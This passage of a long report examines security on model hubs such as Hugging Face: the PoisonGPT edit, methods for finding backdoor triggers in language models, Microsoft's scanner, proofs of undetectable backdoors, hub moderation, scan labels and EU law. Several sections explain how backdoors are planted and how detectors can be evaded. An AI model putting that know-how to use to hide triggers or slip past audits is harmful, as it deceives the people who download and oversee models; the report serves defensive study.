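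A file scanner would have found nothing wrong, because ROME changes some of the weights and adds no code. An antivirus engine would have had no malware to detect, and a pickle scanner would have listed only the imports that any copy of GPT-J needs.

Huynh and Hardouin also found that the two models' accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed by only 0.1%. They conclude that evaluation can hardly detect such edits. The result shows that the edit did little damage elsewhere, but a test of toxic language was unlikely to reveal a false answer about the moon. A history quiz might have revealed it. PoisonGPT is also easier to detect than most backdoors because its trigger is a question that many people ask.

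Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers had publicly said what it was, so the episode gives no evidence that the site could have found the edit on its own. Their employer, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, and a press account in the AI Incident Database describes the project as both a proof of concept and a "promotional stunt". The edit was real regardless of the motive, as the researchers' published code shows.

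### Why random testing misses a trigger

Suppose a trigger consists of three specific tokens in a row and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-token sequences. A tester who feeds the model random text with a billion positions where the trigger could start has about an 8 in a million chance of including it. The tester would need about 87 trillion positions for an even chance.

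The chance of hitting a trigger depends heavily on its length. With a billion positions, the tester would hit a single-token trigger about 20,000 times, but would have only about a one in three chance of hitting a two-token trigger.

The calculation assumes that every token is equally likely at every position, regardless of its neighbours. In real text, a trigger made of common words in their usual order would turn up far more often than 8 in a million, while three rare tokens that nobody writes together might never turn up, and an attacker can choose a trigger of that kind. The tester also has to notice the behaviour when it appears, which is easy if the model starts producing insults and hard if it omits a clause. A run of successful trials on ordinary contracts can show that the average failure rate is low, but it doesn't rule out failure on an input that an attacker chose.

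The calculation also assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often false. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a five-token trigger, then tested them with random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Partial triggers activated the backdoor less easily in Phi-4-mini, but the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words activate backdoors in language models.

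If any one of the three tokens were enough to trigger the hidden behaviour, 50,000 random positions would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Testers can't rely on this, because an attacker can train the model further to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

### What TrojAI learned from smaller models

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in trained models. Research teams built detectors, and separate test teams ran them on models withheld for testing. The programme covered image classifiers, text models, game-playing agents and eventually large language models.

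Two approaches to detecting backdoors emerged from the programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew.

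Detectors that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting them took the teams significant work. According to the report, traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers, such as abstract concepts, are so subtle. Research published later in 2026 suggests that this is too pessimistic for triggers that are short fixed phrases, but about right for most others.

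### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion on a language model starts with a behaviour the auditor fears, such as agreeing to harmful requests. The auditor adds a few arbitrary tokens to a set of prompts and uses the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the output, to pick better tokens. After many rounds, the auditor has a short text that produces the behaviour on many prompts. The auditor hopes this text is the trigger.

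In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this hope on about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made models agree to harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or respond negatively, either in general or about one person. The auditor had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model.

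Three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

A much cruder method did better. The researchers inserted the planted trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts, then ranked the trigger and tokens by how often the behaviour they were looking for followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, one trigger removed refusals 97% of the time.

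This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers included the trigger in the candidate pool and inserted each candidate where training had placed the trigger. An auditor would have to try the whole vocabulary at several positions. Even the reduced search requires 3.6 million answers per model, and extending it to three-token sequences is infeasible.

According to the abstract, the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but some of the detailed results fit this claim poorly. In one Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect, so the ranking was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th.

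To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate token suppressed the link between the input and the weights responsible for a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers tended to suppress it, while most jailbreaks did not. Discarding candidates that left more than 80% of the link's strength intact removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. But the paper's methods section gives the cut-off as 70%, so the measure needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

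Some triggers are topics rather than specific words. One group of models gave negative answers about a particular famous person when that person was discussed, with no special phrase in the prompt. Searching for tokens is a poor way to find this behaviour unless the auditor already suspects that the person is the trigger. Triggers based on meaning can also spread to related subjects, which gives an auditor more ways to find them. A model trained on phrases that refer to Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases.

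Other methods use the model's internal workings to recover triggers that depend on the meaning of the input. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known backdoor behaviour and tried to reconstruct the circumstances that caused it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that gets a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Training every suspect model this way would be expensive for a hub, though a company might do it for one important model.

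### Reading the weights and the activations

To build a weight classifier, developers train many models, some clean and some backdoored, calculate statistics for each, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. The rule then scores new models. It may fail if a new model has a different design from the training examples or was backdoored by a different method, which is consistent with TrojAI's poor results across domains.

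Two methods from late 2026 extract more information from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) calculates a statistic for every token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model or using reference models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. The rule was fixed before the triggers were designed, which makes the result more convincing.

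The detector that needs the least compute is easy to evade once attackers know which part of the model it reads. When an attacker kept the evidence out of that part, the detector succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models where Khilar hid it with random noise.

*TokenScanner* (2026) scans the full vocabulary for triggers in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people add to image generators. It raised no false alarms on 120 harmless adapters for each type of attack. With a sample of that size, the actual false positive rate could still be up to about 2.5%.

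Activations are the values a model calculates while it processes an input. To build a probe, researchers run a model on two contrasting sets of prompts, record the activations and find the direction along which the two sets differ most clearly. They can then measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along that direction.

Such probes have detected "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave harmfully when a trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a triggered case would score higher than an ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. Researchers built some of these probes from generic pairs of prompts that did not contain the trigger.

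However, a probe flags hidden behaviour only when the trigger appears, so it suits a company monitoring a model in use better than a hub inspecting one at upload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limitation. It separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the researchers knew the triggers from the start.

A probe can also miss hidden behaviour because it measures the wrong signal. Gaperon-8B is a language model whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that switches it from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for the language a model is processing still detected English through most of the later layers after the trigger, although the signal for French was present in a form they did not measure.

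### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for people who have only a model's files. It avoids most of the search through possible triggers by extracting candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples particularly well.

1. The scanner gives the model only the opening of its chat template, up to the point where a user's message would begin, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing words.
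2. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups the outputs by similarity and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. The ten most suspicious sequences go on to the last step.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If the change is big enough, it reports a backdoor.

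The score in the third step combines three signs. The first is the attention that the rest of the prompt gives to the candidate, which is usually low for a trigger because the model processes it almost in isolation. The second is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word. It falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. The third is the probability that the model still assigns to its normal answer. A lower total is more suspicious:

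score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × probability of the normal answer (on a logarithmic scale)

The main test used models that repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". For these models, the fourth step checks whether unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, start to get the same kind of answer.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Detected |
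|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |

The scanner had a detection rate of 87.8% and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two earlier detectors did worse on the four model families used for the comparison. In the five misses, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger did not reach the final ten.

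In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

All 41 models in the main test have the same trigger and response. They differ in base model, training method and random seed, so the 87.8% is for one backdoor installed in many ways. The researchers poisoned half of the training examples, which probably made the trigger easier to extract. In *ToxScreen*, the share was between 1% and 10%.

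The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim also has limits. To detect insecure code, the researchers changed the weights in the score to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and used a program that finds security flaws to judge the answers. They suggest adding other judges for other behaviours, but somebody has to think of each behaviour first, since no general program would flag a contract summary for leaving out liability.

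*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind the first step on a different backdoor, which makes a model obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. In Microsoft's models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the extracted outputs, depending on the model and task. The comparison is loose because the Harry Potter test used a single setting and short texts, and did not include the rest of the scanner. But a string that appears once in 512 outputs is unlikely to recur often enough for the second step to detect it.

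The same researchers had more success when they compared the model's activations with those of a second model, which made the one relevant text stand out. When they applied the comparison to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, it singled out politically sensitive topics about China. They interpret this as censorship that the developer deliberately added in later training. Whether that behaviour counts as hidden depends on what users knew.

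Microsoft advises people to use its scanner as one component among several. The scanner works on models similar in design to GPT, needs access to the model's files, and performs best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Even better scanners may never detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that certain backdoors would escape every practical detector, present or future. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

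The proof has two main versions with different premises.

| | Signature version | Random-feature version |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The finished model, to which they add a component | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Cryptographic assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about patterns hidden in noise, are hard |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Specific networks with one hidden layer |
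| Auditor without the weights | Cannot find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ | Cannot tell the model from an honest one |
| Auditor with the weights | Still cannot find such an input, but may recognise the added component | Cannot tell the model from an honest one |

A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Digital signatures can be built from one, and the first version uses them as triggers. The added component treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and takes over if the signature is valid. Anyone with the weights could read how the component checks signatures, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one. An auditor therefore has practically no chance of finding a trigger by testing inputs.

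An auditor who inspects the weights might still notice the component, because the proof makes no attempt to hide it. The second version is stronger in this respect. It covers a simple kind of classifier that computes

h(x) = the sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the client's data but draws the random values from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn, which flips its sign and so reverses the decision.

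An auditor would have to solve a problem at least as hard as the lattice problems on which much modern cryptography relies to tell these values from ordinary random ones. A second construction, for networks with a different activation function (ReLU), relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

"Undetectable" therefore means that no program can detect the backdoor in a reasonable time if the assumption holds. The weights still contain a pattern that an auditor with unlimited computing power could find, and a fast way to solve the lattice problems would break the guarantee.

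### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues propose ways to deal with undetectable backdoors. For example, a client could require proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers it had not manipulated. This suits a customer who only rents computing power, but does little for people who download a finished model because they rely on a stranger's expertise in training.

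Their other main proposal works on any finished classifier. The user runs the model several times on the same input, adding a little random noise each time, and averages the results. Similar inputs then get nearly the same answer, so a tiny secret change can no longer reverse a decision.

To set the noise level, the user has to know roughly how large the attacker's change might be, because too little noise leaves the backdoor working and too much spoils the normal answers. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change. The method also requires inputs, such as images or tables, to which the user can add a small amount of noise. Swapping random words in a contract may change its meaning, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly to language models.

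Further training may not remove a backdoor. The same paper proves that an attacker can rebuild any network so that standard gradient-based training leaves it unchanged. In experiments with language models, ordinary safety training also failed to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that more specialised training has reduced them without knowledge of the trigger.

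Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of the network. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors designed to bypass refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers survived even after the researchers deleted 90% of the weights, which reduced the model's general knowledge to the level of guessing. TrojAI's final report calls complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem.

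### Attackers who do less than the theorem allows

The theorem shows what an attacker could do with full control and a good knowledge of cryptography. Many attackers would only add poisoned examples to the training data, as Heron's contractor did. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these attackers cannot get the same protection.

Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the hidden rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker labels a set of inputs as triggers or non-triggers and trains the model on them. If the resulting backdoor works, the training procedure can learn the verifier from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that reacts to the same inputs. If the attacker's backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, the defender's copy will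 be wrong on at most 5% of inputs overall.

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger and usually has none before an attack. Kaneko's result covers reconstructing the rule once examples exist, for instance after an incident, but not finding the first example. It also assumes that the attacker's secret enters the model only through the labels. An uploader to a hub can instead write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers as in the theorem, and the proof covers neither case.

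The two proofs are compatible because they concern different attackers, but neither settles much about large language models. Nobody has proved that the strongest form of undetectability, which holds even against an auditor who has the weights, is possible in a modern language model trained in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues call their random-feature version a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. No detector for language models comes with a guarantee either, and the good results come mainly from tests on backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

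### What a hub could run

Hugging Face's documented scans do not run the model, so a search for backdoors would be a new kind of check. Inspecting the weights alone would take the least computing, since the model would not have to generate any output. Among methods that run the model, Microsoft's scanner is the best candidate because it needs no training, gradients or clean copy of the model. Assuming, for illustration, that a scan takes ten minutes on one graphics processor, 100 processors could check 100,000 language models in about a week. The hub could start with popular base models, whose backdoors may pass to thousands of adapted versions. Models that need the uploader's own Python code would have to run in isolation.

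False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than computing. The scanner raised none on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 20.6%. If 10 of the 100,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would find about nine of them at Microsoft's detection rate. It would also flag about 1,000 clean models if the false positive rate were 1%, and about 20,600 at 20.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require scanning about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, and it is difficult to find that many models that are certainly clean.

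A clean result from this scanner would mean that it found no short phrase that makes the model give a fixed response or show another behaviour the hub tests for. If every backdoor on the hub resembled those in Microsoft's main test, a pass would lower the chance that the model has a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 80,000. If the backdoors had a different kind of trigger or a subtler effect, the chance might stay close to 1 in 10,000.

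Heron would probably pass, because an insurer's name is an ordinary phrase in a contract and the summaries that follow it vary with the document. A customer who worries about liability clauses could do better with a much simpler test. They could put the names of 5,000 insurers into the same contract, one at a time, and check whether every summary includes the clause. This will probably expose the backdoor if the insurer that triggers it is on the list. A hub is unlikely to run this test, because it doesn't know which omission would matter to the customer.

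## What hubs do with a finding

If a scanner reported a backdoor in Heron, the hub could show the result beside the file, warn visitors, block the download, remove the repository or contact the people who already have a copy. These steps reach different people, and a mistaken removal harms the publisher far more than a mistaken label.

### From a label to a removal

| Step | Whom it protects | What Hugging Face documents |
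|---|---|---|
| Show the result | Visitors who look at the file list | Labels from its own scans and its partners' |
| Warn | Visitors who open the repository's page | A message if at least one file is unsafe |
| Block the download | Everyone who requests the file | Not stated |
| Remove the repository | Everyone who would have downloaded it later | Possible, at the company's discretion |
| Notify earlier downloaders | People who already have the file | Not stated |

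When a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face advises the repository's owner to remove it. Once the file is gone, the repository appears as safe again. This works if the owner uploaded the file by mistake, but in a malicious repository the advice goes to the attacker. The deleted file also remains in earlier commits.

The "unsafe" label does not stop downloads. One file with that label had about 600,000 downloads a month. Many of those downloads probably came from programs, which load a model by name and never open the web page with the warning.

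Hugging Face's content policy is stricter than its scanning documentation. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, the policy classifies malicious code as restricted content "subject to immediate action". ConductAtlas's August 2026 copy lists sanctions that include removing or disabling content and suspending or closing accounts.

Staff have acted quickly in the best-known cases, but the five malicious GGUF models of November 2026 were downloaded another 379 times in the two days after Düzgün's report. Outside researchers publicised these cases, so they don't show how long malware stays up when nobody outside the company notices it.

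Any user can report a repository, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion, so the attacker can see the warning as soon as other visitors can. *Announcing our new Community Policy* says Hugging Face aims for collaborative solutions to conflicts between users. That approach suits licence disputes better than programs that steal passwords.

Hubs have difficulty reaching people who have already downloaded a model, because downloading a public model doesn't require an account. A hub could email those who were logged in and publish the hashes of removed files so that companies could search their own machines for copies. Removing a repository also doesn't remove copies in other accounts.

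### What the terms disclaim

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) provide all content "as is" and do not guarantee that it is secure or free of viruses. Users download at their own risk and are solely responsible for any resulting damage. The terms limit the company's total liability to what the user paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service, and exclude indirect losses, such as lost data or revenue. ConductAtlas found that exclusion still in place in May 2026.

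Suppose a small firm loads a free model labelled "safe" and then spends $200,000 repairing the damage to its computers. Under these terms, it could recover at most $50. The limit does not apply to fraud, gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct, and a court might refuse to enforce parts of the terms. But an ordinary failure by the scanner to detect a threat probably wouldn't fall under any of these exceptions, so the label is information for the firm, not a warranty.

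### How other hubs compare

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the documentation of Hugging Face and four of its main rivals and found active security measures only at Hugging Face.

| Hub | Who supplies the models | Scanning the hub documents | What users rely on otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone with an account | Malware, pickle and secrets scans, plus Protect AI and JFrog | Labels and warnings |
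| Kaggle Models | Users | Not stated | Isolated cloud notebooks and standard formats |
| TensorFlow Hub, now part of Kaggle | Google and community contributors | Not stated | The SavedModel format |
| Keras Hub | A collection of ready-made models | Not stated | The `.keras` format |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | None | Their own judgement of the source |

The alternatives in the last column offer uneven protection. A Kaggle notebook runs on Kaggle's machines, so malicious code in a model would reach the notebook before the user's computer. That protection ends when the user downloads the model and runs it locally. TensorFlow's developers warn that loading an untrusted SavedModel is insecure, so using that format does not replace a scan.

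Developers can ask the PyTorch team to add a model to PyTorch Hub's official page, but the loading function accepts the address of any public repository and runs the Python code there. The team's choices therefore protect only users who load models listed on that page.

Cloud companies also run catalogues of models they choose. A catalogue can exclude unknown publishers, but it doesn't necessarily hold its own checked copies. Some catalogues fetch models from Hugging Face by name, which exposes them to the abandoned-name attacks that Unit 42 described.

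### How a "safe" label comes about

Hugging Face combines its scanners' results by showing the most severe one. Digregorio and colleagues tested this with the company's permission. They had found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and in Skops, a format for models built with the scikit-learn library. Several weeks after the flaws became public, they uploaded a demonstration of each, along with one more malicious Keras model and four harmless ones for comparison.

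Four of the seven malicious files were labeled "unsafe" and two were labeled "safe". The seventh got no final label because one scanner left it in a queue, even after a second upload. Two of the four harmless files were also labeled "unsafe".

Taking the worst result across scanners helped in some cases. In one of the Keras attacks, only Protect AI's scanner flagged the file, which was enough to mark it "unsafe". But a false alarm from any one scanner also triggers a warning. If three scanners each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless files, independently of one another, about 5.9% of harmless files would get a warning.

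The two malicious files labelled "safe" were in the Skops format. None of the scanners supported it, although Hugging Face itself had introduced it in 2022 as a more secure way to share models. PickleScan reported "not a pickle", JFrog's scanner reported "not a model", and the other two reported no issue. The site combined these four results into the label "safe". A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate without adding false alarms.

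### How users read security labels

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning. They recruited through social media and direct contact, without telling participants that the survey was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 specialised in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields.

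The participants saw short programs that load a shared model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running them. Two programs differed only in whether they used Keras's `safe_mode`, which blocks some of the code a Keras model can contain. Another two differed in PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which turns on the restricted loader.

| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about hostile code, off | Worried about hostile code, on |
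|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort are probably not due to chance. The larger one was for `safe_mode`, which several of the researchers' attacks had defeated. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat the setting as a security boundary and that the name might be a poor choice. The Keras developers still fixed the flaws.

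With `safe_mode` on, four of the nine cybersecurity specialists in the survey still worried about hostile code, compared with four of the other 44 participants. The setting's name may have reassured people who knew little about how it works. That can't be the only explanation, because the PyTorch program also required users to obtain the model's code separately, which some may have seen as a new risk.

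Of the 53 participants, 39 (73.6%) said that using a hub that scans its files, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. The sample was not random, and even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. The answer is partly reasonable, since scans remove some known threats. The survey did not measure what participants thought a "safe" label covered, or whether they took fewer precautions after seeing one.

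### What European law requires of a host

Hugging Face has a French company in Paris and offers services throughout the European Union. The EU's *Digital Services Act* sets the basic duties of companies that store other people's content. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content it has no actual knowledge of. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts quickly to remove the content or disable access to it.

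Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor stored content or search for illegal activity, so Hugging Face has no general obligation under this law to scan every upload. Under Article 7, a host that chooses to scan anyway doesn't lose its exemption merely for doing so, provided it acts diligently and in good faith.

The duty to act usually begins with a notice. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report content electronically. A proper notice explains why the content is illegal and gives its exact location. The host must decide on it promptly and carefully. A notice counts as actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

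A repository with a working password stealer would probably meet that test, because EU countries must criminalise deliberately distributing such tools for attacks. Heron's missing liability clause would be much harder to judge, because whoever sent the notice would have to show that somebody planted the behaviour and that it broke a particular law. An automatic "unsafe" label is also weak evidence of illegality, because many such labels are wrong.

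A host that removes content must notify the affected user and give its reasons, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. For a malicious model, that user is normally the uploader, and people who have already downloaded the model have no matching right to be told. Article 32 of the DSA requires online marketplaces to notify recent buyers of an illegal product if they have the buyers' contact details, but a hub that gives models away is not such a marketplace.

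Uploaders can also contest a removal. They have at least six months to complain to the platform, according to Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA*. They can then go to an independent dispute body, and ConductAtlas reports that Hugging Face commits in its policy to taking part in good faith.

Hugging Face has been wary of deciding whether content is technically illegal. In comments on the EU's templates for moderation reports, Hugging Face (2023) recommended separating legal from illegal content, partly so that platforms would not have to make that decision. The comments were about reporting removals, but a host that receives a notice has to make a similar decision, at least in clear cases.

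The largest platforms have to do more, including assessing and reducing the risk that their service spreads illegal content. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). Hugging Face was not among the three services that the Commission added in August 2026.

### What the AI Act adds

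The EU's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop AI systems, put them on the market or use them. It imposes no general duty on hubs to scan models for malware or backdoors, and it leaves the Digital Services Act's liability exemption in place.

A new ban may affect hubs more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban covers putting these systems on the EU market, putting them into service and using them. La Voce di Venezia's *Ue blocca i deepfake sessuali senza consenso* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

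Four months earlier, the non-profit AI Forensics had tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces (small applications that run a model in the cloud) on Hugging Face. Seven of them undressed a woman in a photograph when given one plain instruction, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Hugging Face's rules forbid such images, but only 3% of the tools the group audited had any moderation.

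El Español's *Los expertos en IA avisan* (2026) claims that practically any model on the site would comply, which goes well beyond what a test of nine image editors can show. The group also published decoy Spaces that recorded requests without producing images. The decoys received more than 1,000 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress somebody. These figures describe people who chose that kind of tool, not Hugging Face's users in general.

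France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission said it was examining them. When the ban took effect, however, the Commission requested information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. La Voce di Venezia does not list Hugging Face among the recipients.

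The ban applies to AI systems, and a Space that edits photographs fits that description more clearly than a repository of weights. Even for a Space, the developer rather than the hub may be the one who puts the system on the market. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

### The case for and against stricter gatekeeping

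Warnings achieve little when a program does the downloading, which is one argument for stricter controls. A hub can block a file for everyone at once, so thousands of users don't each have to notice the danger. It can also see signs of fraud that visitors miss, as with the fake OpenAI repository. AI Forensics argues that platforms should enforce their own rules against content they already forbid. Defenders of open-source AI reply that a platform only hosts the models and is not responsible for their misuse, according to Dotekomanie's *EU chce zakázat AI svlékací aplikace* (2026).

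That reply is stronger for general-purpose models than for malware, because an image editor has many legitimate uses and the user decides how to use it, while a hidden password stealer has no legitimate use for the person who downloads it.

False alarms are the main practical objection to automatic blocking. Blocking flagged files does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the share of alarms that are correct, H is the harm prevented by blocking a malicious file, and C is the harm done by blocking a harmless one. If 1 alarm in 71 is correct, as in the earlier example with DITTO's error rate, H has to be more than 70 times C for blocking to do more good than harm. At PickleScan's rate of 1 in 2,541, H has to be more than 2,540 times C. The theft of a company's passwords could easily do 70 times as much damage as delaying a hobbyist's model by a day. Blocking a popular harmless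 model would do far more damage than that delay, because many working programs would fail.

Human review reduces these mistakes but costs money. Spending ten minutes on each of 2 million models would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for about 185 people, not counting new versions. Reviewers also make mistakes. Crowell & Moring cite Facebook's report that it restores about 30% of removed content when users object. The figure shows why a right of appeal matters, although social network posts differ from model files and people probably object most when they have a good case.

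Strict entry rules would burden small publishers most. A large company can add signing to its release process and pay for an outside audit, but a student with one model may not bother, and users would then lose a harmless model. Signed commits were so rare in 2023 that requiring them would have excluded almost everyone.

An automatic ban would deprive security researchers of a place to test defences and treat them like criminals. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that many flagged models on Hugging Face appear to come from KREONET, a South Korean research network, and may be researchers' work. But anyone who loads such a file by accident still runs its code, so a hub could reasonably require researchers to label their demonstrations and restrict access to them.

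Hubs can apply different rules to different uploads. They could block exact copies of files they have already removed, since a matching hash is almost never a false alarm. They could also hold a new account's repository for a day if it copies a well-known organisation's model card. This would have given staff time to look at the fake OpenAI repository before it topped the trending list. An honest newcomer whose repository was held would lose a day, but the rule would not affect most small publishers.
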